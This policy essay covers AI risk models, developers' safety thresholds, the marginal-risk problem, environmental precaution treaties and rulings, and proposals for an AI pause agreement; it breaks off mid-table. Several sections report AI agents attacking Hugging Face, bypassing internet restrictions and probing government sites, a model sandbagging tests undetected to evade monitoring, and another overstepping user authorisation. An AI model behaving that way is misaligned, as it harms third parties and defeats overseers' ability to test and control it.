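Researchers can use these estimates for rough rankings. In the MIT survey, the five worst risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The survey is better evidence that experts consider these five more dangerous than the risks near the bottom. Even a rough ranking depends on the question, since over-reliance on AI came twentieth for severity but eighth when experts named the risks that concerned them most.

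Risk models are better used to compare safeguards, because errors in the rest of a model often cancel out. If one safeguard halves the success rate of an attack and another prevents a quarter of the attempts, the first is more effective whether the yearly loss is $5 million or $500 million. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree greatly about the damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. The comparison fails if attackers switch to a route that the model leaves out. It also does not show whether the better safeguard is worth its cost, which depends on the size of the loss.

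The models lack what is needed to estimate an absolute probability. The workshop experts said that a model covering only a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees.

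A regulator could still use a lower bound to show that a system exceeds a risk limit. If the limit is $1 billion of expected damage a year and one well-supported cyber scenario comes to $2 billion, the system is over the limit, whatever the modellers have left out. If the scenario comes to $200 million, the regulator has learned very little about whether the system is under the limit.

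## Whether risk thresholds have restrained AI developers

A developer that cannot prove its system's risk is below a tolerable limit can still promise to stop, or to add safeguards, when the system reaches some other threshold. Since 2023 AI companies have published such thresholds, usually capability thresholds, and some governments have since written them into rules. Such a promise restrains a company only if it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model or leaving out a feature.

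### What companies and governments have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they considered a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the promises. The companies chose their own thresholds, but 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

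Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published the safety frameworks they promised and six others, including the French developer Mistral, had not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is developing it. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework gives no probability for such harm, so it sets no limit on the risk.

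In the European Union, developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each large-scale risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must estimate how likely and severe the harm is, but it may do so in words rather than numbers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

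| Document | Probability | Ability or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments by companies | None | Whatever each company considers "intolerable" |
| Seoul statement by 27 countries | None | Abilities that could pose "severe risks" |
| OpenAI's framework | None | High and Critical abilities, tied to thousands of casualties |
| xAI's framework | None | Misuse causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
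| EU code of practice | Estimated by the developer, in words or numbers | Tiers of ability chosen by the developer |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |

None of the six contains a tolerable-risk limit. The laws have still had some effect on what companies cover. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its other framework in 2025.

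### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent meant that a framework did not mention the subject, 10 per cent that it barely did, and 100 per cent that its treatment was exemplary. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

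| What the criterion asked for | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A description in words of the harm the company will not accept | Eight at 25% or more, best 75% |
| A tolerance stated as probability times severity | None above 10% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Reasons to think the thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | None above 50%, six at 10% or less |
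| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | Four at 50%, eight at 25% or less |

Meta earned its 10 per cent on the second criterion for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on measuring risk. On the third, no company made a promise such as keeping the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help below 1 per cent.

The scores depend partly on the assessors' judgement, and some of the assessors had helped to write the proposal that the criteria come from. The scores also measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything, or score badly while managing its risks carefully in private. But it takes little judgement to see whether a framework contains a probability. The fourth criterion matters more for safety. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to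 derive capability thresholds from a tolerable-risk limit, and without that limit nobody can say whether a threshold is set at the right level.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version of the framework dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

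Competition was the deciding factor in this case. The threshold could not bind Anthropic to its pledge because Anthropic had written both, and California's law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long explanation with unexplained changes at other companies. Anthropic's reasoning is consistent with Amodei's call in September for all developers to slow down together, since a company that pauses alone may only lose its lead to a rival.

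### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its 2025 framework. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level. OpenAI writes those standards itself. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

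In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of the training of Astra, a model it was still developing, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical.

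On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, opening a file in a browser let Astra take over the computer. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but initially let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

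OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, although Astra had played no part in it. The threshold seems to have influenced the terms of release more than the pause. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse, delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its features, but still released it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

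OpenAI judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests that used tricks to get past its defences, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other defences, such as software that monitors accounts, but its announcement did not give the probability that all of them would fail together.

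OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. This could weaken future thresholds, because a capability threshold works only if tests reveal what a model can do. Astra's abilities showed up clearly, but a low score from a later model might be weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

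OpenAI was also later in updating the framework than it had led people to expect. In 2025 it said it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in mid-August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it already had evidence that Astra might have reached that level.

An earlier case is better evidence that a threshold can work without an incident. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced more testing, stronger safeguards and tighter security. This is the company's own account, and it describes added protection but no delay.

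### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decisions since

On 28 September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the clearest case of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. But the model failed a test of its behaviour, not of whether it had crossed a new capability threshold. OpenAI had tightened its standards for behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, so that incident probably contributed more than the 2025 framework did. Around the same time, OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models, and news reports attribute that pause to an incident too. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses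 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got round restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said it was still holding models back when it needed more time to meet its standards. It now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These rules are stricter than the 2025 framework in several respects, but OpenAI can change them, just as it changed the framework.

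Meanwhile, the Critical threshold no longer prevented release. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that the browser's maker had begun to fix them. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers in the same programme within weeks. Vetting customers may be a sensible way to manage such a model, since defenders gain from it too, but it is a much weaker restraint than a halt to development.

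OpenAI presented all of these as its own decisions. California can fine a developer up to a million dollars each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. That maximum is also far less than a leading model costs to train.

### Marginal risk

Under several frameworks, developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor had a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic caused "would be small". Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that a rival had already matched might not cross it.

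If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a virus, withholding an equally capable one protects almost no one. This reasoning is often sound for a single decision, but it causes problems when every company follows it.

Suppose that without AI the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 per year. Each company may release a model that raises the chance by no more than 20 per cent above the level its rivals' models have already produced.

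| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous level | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8,300 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 20% | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 20% | 6 times |
| 25 | 1 in 105 | 20% | 95 times |

All 25 releases obey the rule, yet the risk ends up 95 times as high as it began because the baseline moves with each release. If companies measured every model against the world without AI, the second release would break the rule. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model does not make the test easier to pass.

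OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must announce the change, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, but if the rival's safeguards stopped half of all malicious requests, OpenAI's could go from stopping 99 per cent to stopping 51 per cent and still be more protective, letting through 49 malicious requests in 100 instead of 1. OpenAI would also have to argue that this hardly affected the overall risk because criminals could already use the rival's model, and a third company could then make the same argument about OpenAI.

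### The defence of thresholds that can change

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for not using probabilities. The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, accepts that a tolerable-risk limit is most directly linked to harm but, like Koessler and colleagues, considers the risk from AI too hard to estimate for such a limit to work yet. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a limit on it would be unreliable because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Forum expects tolerable-risk limits to become more useful if risk estimates improve.

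Astra supports part of this argument. OpenAI's testers could establish that the model found unknown flaws and exploited them, but nobody could have determined whether its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was above Russell's 1 in 100 million. If the framework had contained only that number, OpenAI and its critics might still be arguing about whether the model had crossed it.

Companies should be able to correct a bad threshold as they learn more about their models. But they have a commercial reason to loosen thresholds, and several changes have done so. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024.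 It replaced the figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might be correcting a mistake or leaving details out of a public document, but outsiders cannot tell unless the company publishes its reasons.

This is a reason to have somebody other than the developer approve changes, and to publish the evidence behind them, though it does not make a probability easier to measure. OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards that position. On 30 November it called for common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing they had adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people could monitor a system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI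 had released Astra in September after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

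## Precaution in environmental treaties and courts

OpenAI has proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they cross a threshold. Governments have used similar rules in environmental law for decades. Treaties on ocean dumping, fishing, genetically modified crops and the ozone layer require or allow countries to act before anyone can prove harm. Some of these treaties changed what companies did, and others had much less effect.

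### The wording of Principle 15

The best-known statement of the precautionary approach is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity as *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. States are to apply the approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". In evidence on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee treated the part about capabilities as the commitment and the rest as the definition, which Canada copied into its environmental protection law.

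The damage has to be serious or irreversible, not necessarily both. The principle sets no standard for how much evidence makes something a threat. If a government has strong but incomplete evidence that a pesticide kills bees, it cannot use the remaining doubt as a reason to wait. But a government with only one small study can reply that it is waiting for evidence of a threat, not for full certainty.

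"Cost-effective" usually describes the cheapest way to reach a goal. If two filters remove the same pollutant for 1 million and 3 million dollars, the cheaper one is cost-effective however dangerous the pollutant is. But officials also use the term for measures that are worth their cost. To judge that, they need to know how much harm a filter would prevent, which is what they are uncertain about.

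The principle also leaves open who has the burden of proof, which measures to take and how long to keep them. It is part of a declaration, not a treaty, so it is not binding by itself. According to the legal commentary *Stockholm Declaration* (2014), the Rio text was a compromise, less ambitious than the charter of rights and obligations that people had expected. Governments that wanted binding rules on precaution had to write more specific ones into treaties.

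### A list of what countries may dump at sea

The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of listed wastes at sea and let ships dump most other wastes with a permit. The London Protocol of 1996 reversed this. It requires countries to prohibit all dumping except for seven categories of waste, which include dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships (IEA Database Project, *London Dumping Protocol*, 1996). Even these need a permit, and the authorities must refuse one if a waste is "so poorly characterized" that nobody can assess its effects.

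A regulator can therefore stop a company from dumping a new chemical without showing that the chemical is harmful. The company may not dump it because it is not on the list, and ignorance about its effects counts against the company. This is the clearest example in environmental law of a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

The protocol's general duty of precaution is weaker. It applies only when there is "reason to believe" that a waste is "likely to cause harm", a stricter condition than the one in Principle 15. When a country joins, it can also declare that disputes over that duty may go to arbitration only with its consent. Governments were willing to accept a fixed list, but some did not want outsiders to judge whether they had been cautious enough.

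The protocol entered into force in 2006, according to i-law's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (1996). Its members added carbon dioxide stored under the seabed to the list of what may be dumped in 2006, and voted to remove sewage sludge in 2022. Most of what countries legally dump now is sediment from harbours and shipping channels. It is hard to credit the protocol with much of this improvement, because members of the older convention had already agreed in 1993 to stop dumping industrial and radioactive waste, and Britain stopped dumping sewage sludge in 1998 because of a European law.

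### Fishing limits that depend on how much is known

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate long distances or cross the boundary between national waters and the high seas. It requires countries to be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate" (Centre for International Law, *1995 Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations*, 1995).

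Countries manage fishing with two kinds of number, called reference points. A target reference point is the level of fishing or of fish stocks that managers aim for. A limit reference point is a boundary, such as the smallest population that can still reproduce well. Countries must decide in advance what they will do if a stock passes the limit, and their plans must keep the risk of passing it "very low". If they know too little about a stock to calculate a limit, they must set a provisional one, for example by analogy with a similar stock, and monitor the fishery more closely.

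The agreement does not contain the numbers. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body that advises European governments, has a formula for them. The formula multiplies the limit by e to the power of 1.645σ, where σ measures the uncertainty of the population estimate. If the estimated population is at the resulting level, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the true population is below the limit. The table shows the result for an imaginary stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes.

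| Uncertainty of the estimate (σ) | Estimated population at which managers must act |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118,000 tonnes |
| 0.2 | 139,000 tonnes |
| 0.4 | 193,000 tonnes |

Better surveys allow more fishing, so a fishing fleet has a reason to pay for research. Precaution here still depends on probabilities, which biologists can estimate because they have decades of catch records for many similar stocks.

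Managers used to aim for the rate of fishing that gives the largest catch a stock can sustain. The agreement instead treats this rate as a minimum standard for limits. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, considers this a significant step.

The results are mixed. In 2025 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that about 35 per cent of the world's fish stocks were overfished. It found 87 per cent of tuna stocks at sustainable levels, but only 29 per cent of deep-sea stocks. Some deep-sea stocks fall outside the agreement, but scientists know less about deep-sea fish than about tuna, so countries that followed the agreement's logic would have fished deep-sea stocks more cautiously.

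### Imports that a country can refuse

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically altered seeds. Before an exporter sends a new type of seed for planting, the importing country must receive a notice, and it has 270 days to decide whether to allow the import. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a country that does not answer has not consented, and it may refuse even when the harm is scientifically uncertain.

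The Cartagena Protocol allows an importing country to be cautious but does not require it. Two countries could read the same evidence about a seed, and one could admit it while the other refused. An importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it can make the exporter carry out the assessment and pay for it. According to the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), the exporter can ask for a review if new information appears, and the country must reply with its reasons within 90 days.

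The protocol has had less effect on trade than its text suggests. Most of the trade in modified crops is grain for food, animal feed or processing, which goes through a lighter procedure. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major exporters, never joined. Countries could also refuse modified crops without the protocol. Zambia rejected modified maize offered as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, a year before the protocol took effect. At their tenth meeting, the members were still reminding one another to appoint the officials who receive notices, according to a decision by the Convention on Biological Diversity. The protocol has probably helped most in countries that had no law of their own on modified crops.

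### Acting on the ozone layer before the evidence was in

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, told the Senate that governments had little evidence when they agreed to cut CFCs. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone outside the polar regions, and computer models predicted no global loss for at least 20 more years at existing emissions (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

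One alarming sign came in 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Most scientists considered this an anomaly because the models did not predict it. American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the loss because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. The models were seriously wrong, and using them to filter the data hid the evidence of the error.

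Under the 1987 treaty, industrial countries were to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. About two weeks after they signed it, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia, and that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame.

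The negotiators had planned for new evidence. Expert panels regularly review the science, and the members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They try to agree unanimously, but can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect after six months (Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires a formal amendment. The members brought the date for ending almost all CFC use in industrial countries forward to 1996, and the number of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90.

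Waiting for measurable damage would have been a bad strategy. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from 0.6 to about 2 parts per billion without any visible effect on ozone, and then the ozone collapsed. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades, so nobody could have reversed the damage quickly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, even with the treaty, ozone over Antarctica will not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

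Governments did have numbers, however. An American analysis at the time estimated the benefits of controls to the United States in the trillions of dollars and the costs in the tens of billions. Benedick described the decision as "a balancing of probabilities". The treaty is good evidence that governments can act on an unproven theory, but weaker evidence that they will act when nobody can estimate the harm.

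### Why companies complied with the ozone treaty

Of the four treaties, the Montreal Protocol changed behaviour most clearly. Every country has ratified it, and the WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, measured against the level before the ozone hole appeared. Precaution only partly explains this change.

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market and in 1980 patented a way to make the main substitute, according to Dialogue Earth. The political scientist Adil Najam, in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, argues that market leaders saw an advantage in regulation because new competitors in countries such as India and Mexico could not switch to substitutes as easily. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add that CFCs were becoming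 less profitable for DuPont and that the company faced a threat of regulation at home.

Benedick gives the treaty more credit. He says that its targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that companies began competing to develop substitutes once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. These accounts are compatible, because although DuPont's patent made regulation less threatening to the company, a firm has little reason to build factories for a more expensive substitute while everyone can still buy CFCs.

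Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, came under the same treaty and voting rules as CFCs, but the members delayed its phase-out. Farmers used it on strawberries and tomatoes and had no equally cheap replacement. *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide* attributes the delay to economic gains and scientific evidence that were less obvious to powerful countries. The science and the treaty's precautionary language had less influence when the costs were harder to avoid.

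Trade rules helped bring countries in. Members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. A fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Anyone with good enough instruments could also detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air, whichever factory they came from. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly.

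### Restrictions on technologies before anyone deployed them

CFCs were in millions of products before anyone suspected them. Governments have sometimes tried to act earlier, before an industry exists.

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron to seawater so that plankton grow, absorb carbon dioxide and perhaps carry it to the seabed when they die. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to do this near the Galápagos Islands and sell the carbon credits. It was unclear whether the London Protocol's rules on dumping applied, because they exempt material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, unless placing it there is contrary to the protocol's aims. In 2008 the members resolved that fertilisation was contrary to those aims unless it was legitimate scientific research. Planktos had already abandoned its plan for lack of money.

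The resolution was not binding. In 2012 a company working with an Indigenous village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, partly in the hope of increasing salmon numbers. Canadian officials investigated only afterwards. In 2013 the members adopted a binding amendment that would let them list and control this and other kinds of marine geoengineering. It takes effect only if two-thirds of them accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had.

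In 2010 members of the biodiversity convention went further and asked governments to allow no climate geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except in small, controlled studies. This request is not binding either, and the United States does not belong to the convention. In 2022 an American start-up launched balloons in Mexico that contained sulphur dioxide, which reflects sunlight, and sold "cooling credits". The amounts of gas were far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban a few weeks after the press reported the launches.

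Governments have had more success with fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where melting ice may one day let in fishing fleets. In 2018, nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and the European Union agreed not to allow commercial fishing there for at least 16 years while scientists study the area. Nobody was fishing there yet, so the countries gave up only a possible future catch.

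Deep-sea mining has been much harder to settle. Companies want to collect lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and manganese from the Pacific seabed. In 2023 British researchers visited a strip of seabed where a machine had tested the method in 1979. The machine's tracks were still visible, although some animals had returned. By the end of 2025 about 40 governments supported a ban or a pause.

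International law makes a pause on deep-sea mining hard to maintain. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in international waters, and under a 1994 agreement a country that plans to sponsor a mine can give the Authority two years to finish its rules. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway. The Pacific island state of Nauru used this clause in 2021, and the rules were still unfinished when the deadline passed in July 2023. Under the London Protocol, by contrast, a company has to wait if officials know too little about the risks. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority, and a Canadian company, The Metals Company, applied for an American permit within days. Ocean fertilisation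 and deep-sea mining are at similar stages of scientific uncertainty, but governments want the metals from mining, while hardly anyone was willing to pay for fertilisation.

### What courts have made of precaution

Some national courts took up precaution early, while international courts have been more reserved about it. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* describes a court in New South Wales, Australia, that refused a licence partly because of the precautionary principle. In 1994 Pakistan's Supreme Court thought it reasonable to take preventive measures against electromagnetic fields without a conclusive finding that they harmed people.

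In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan from catching southern bluefin tuna under an "experimental" programme on top of its quota. Japan argued that the extra fishing would help to show whether the stock was recovering. The judges could not settle the scientific dispute, but they told the three countries to act with "prudence and caution", stay within their last agreed quotas and count any experimental catch towards them. They did not mention the precautionary principle by name.

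The order lasted a year, until an arbitration panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order. In 2006 an investigation found evidence that Japan had secretly exceeded its quota for many years, and the countries that manage the fishery cut Japan's quota in half. In 2011 they adopted a formula that sets the catch from survey data. The breeding stock has since risen from roughly 5 per cent of its unfished size to more than 20 per cent. The quota cut and the formula probably helped the tuna far more than the judges' order, which relied on incorrect catch figures.

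In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on Argentina's complaint that a pulp mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between the two countries. Argentina argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove the mill safe. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the countries' river treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina before authorising the mill, but the mill stayed open because Argentina had not proved that it caused the pollution. The court also held that a country must assess the environmental impact of a project that may do significant harm across a border.

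Under general international law, a country has to investigate a possible danger but does not have to prove that it does not exist. Countries that want to put the burden of proof on whoever takes the risk must write that into a treaty, as they did in the London Protocol.

The law-of-the-sea tribunal's seabed chamber went somewhat further in 2011. Nauru had wanted to know what duties a country has when it sponsors a mining company. The chamber's advisory opinion was that such a country must apply a precautionary approach as part of its duty to take proper care, even when the evidence about harm is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This test resembles the plausibility test that some philosophers propose. The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

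In a July 2025 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice held that every country must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that precaution helps determine how much care is enough. A government therefore cannot use the remaining scientific doubt to justify inaction. But climate change is a poor test of precaution, because the scientific reports the court relied on leave little doubt that people are warming the planet. The opinion is not binding, and it did not change the court's 2010 ruling on the burden of proof.

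### Trade law and the cost of being cautious

A country that bans an import as a precaution may have to defend the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules on food safety require governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally, but it must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The European Community, now the European Union, banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges declined to decide whether precaution was a principle of international law, but held that it did not override the duty to assess the risk. They ruled that the assessment did not have to express the risk as a number, and that governments could rely on a respected minority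 of scientists. Science can never prove anything completely safe, however, and the judges held that the uncertainty this leaves was not a risk that could justify a ban. They found that the Europeans' studies did not support the hormone ban.

The Europeans kept the ban despite the ruling. In response, from 1999 the United States imposed extra duties on about 117 million dollars' worth of European goods a year, and Canada imposed smaller ones. The two sides settled most of the dispute in 2009, when Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

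In 2006 a WTO panel ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The panel found that the Europeans had in effect stopped approving new crops between 1999 and 2003, and that this had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans in six European countries, because there was enough evidence to assess the risks and the bans were not based on such an assessment. The Europeans had invoked the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that permits precaution, but the panel did not apply it because the United States had not joined. Such a treaty therefore gives a country little protection against a WTO complaint from a country that never joined it.

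By the time of the ruling, European regulators had resumed approvals, mostly for imported food and feed. In 2015 the European Union let its member countries ban the growing of modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. More than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal.

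## What an AI agreement built on precaution would need

The environmental treaties that changed how companies behaved relied on a few provisions. These set out what fact triggers the rules in a particular case, who has to prove what, what happens while the answer is unknown, which measurement marks the boundary, how members can move that boundary, and how they treat countries that stay out. An AI agreement would need the same provisions, and recent proposals supply some of them.

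### Four proposals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It gives examples of red lines but leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats.

MIRI, the group that expects superintelligence to cause extinction, has a more detailed plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction enough to justify the halt.

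In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison quotes its one request, that the US government support work with other countries on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that becomes necessary, so someone would still have to decide when slowing down was necessary.

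In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Evaluators could supply the facts that an agreement needs, but governments would still have to decide which facts are grounds for stopping a company.

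### Triggers that need a probability and triggers that need a fact

The Global Call and MIRI's draft do suggest triggers, which the table lists alongside Stuart Russell's tolerable-risk limit. An "operation" is one arithmetic step on a computer, and 10²⁴ is a trillion trillion.

| Trigger | Proposed by | What an inspector must establish |
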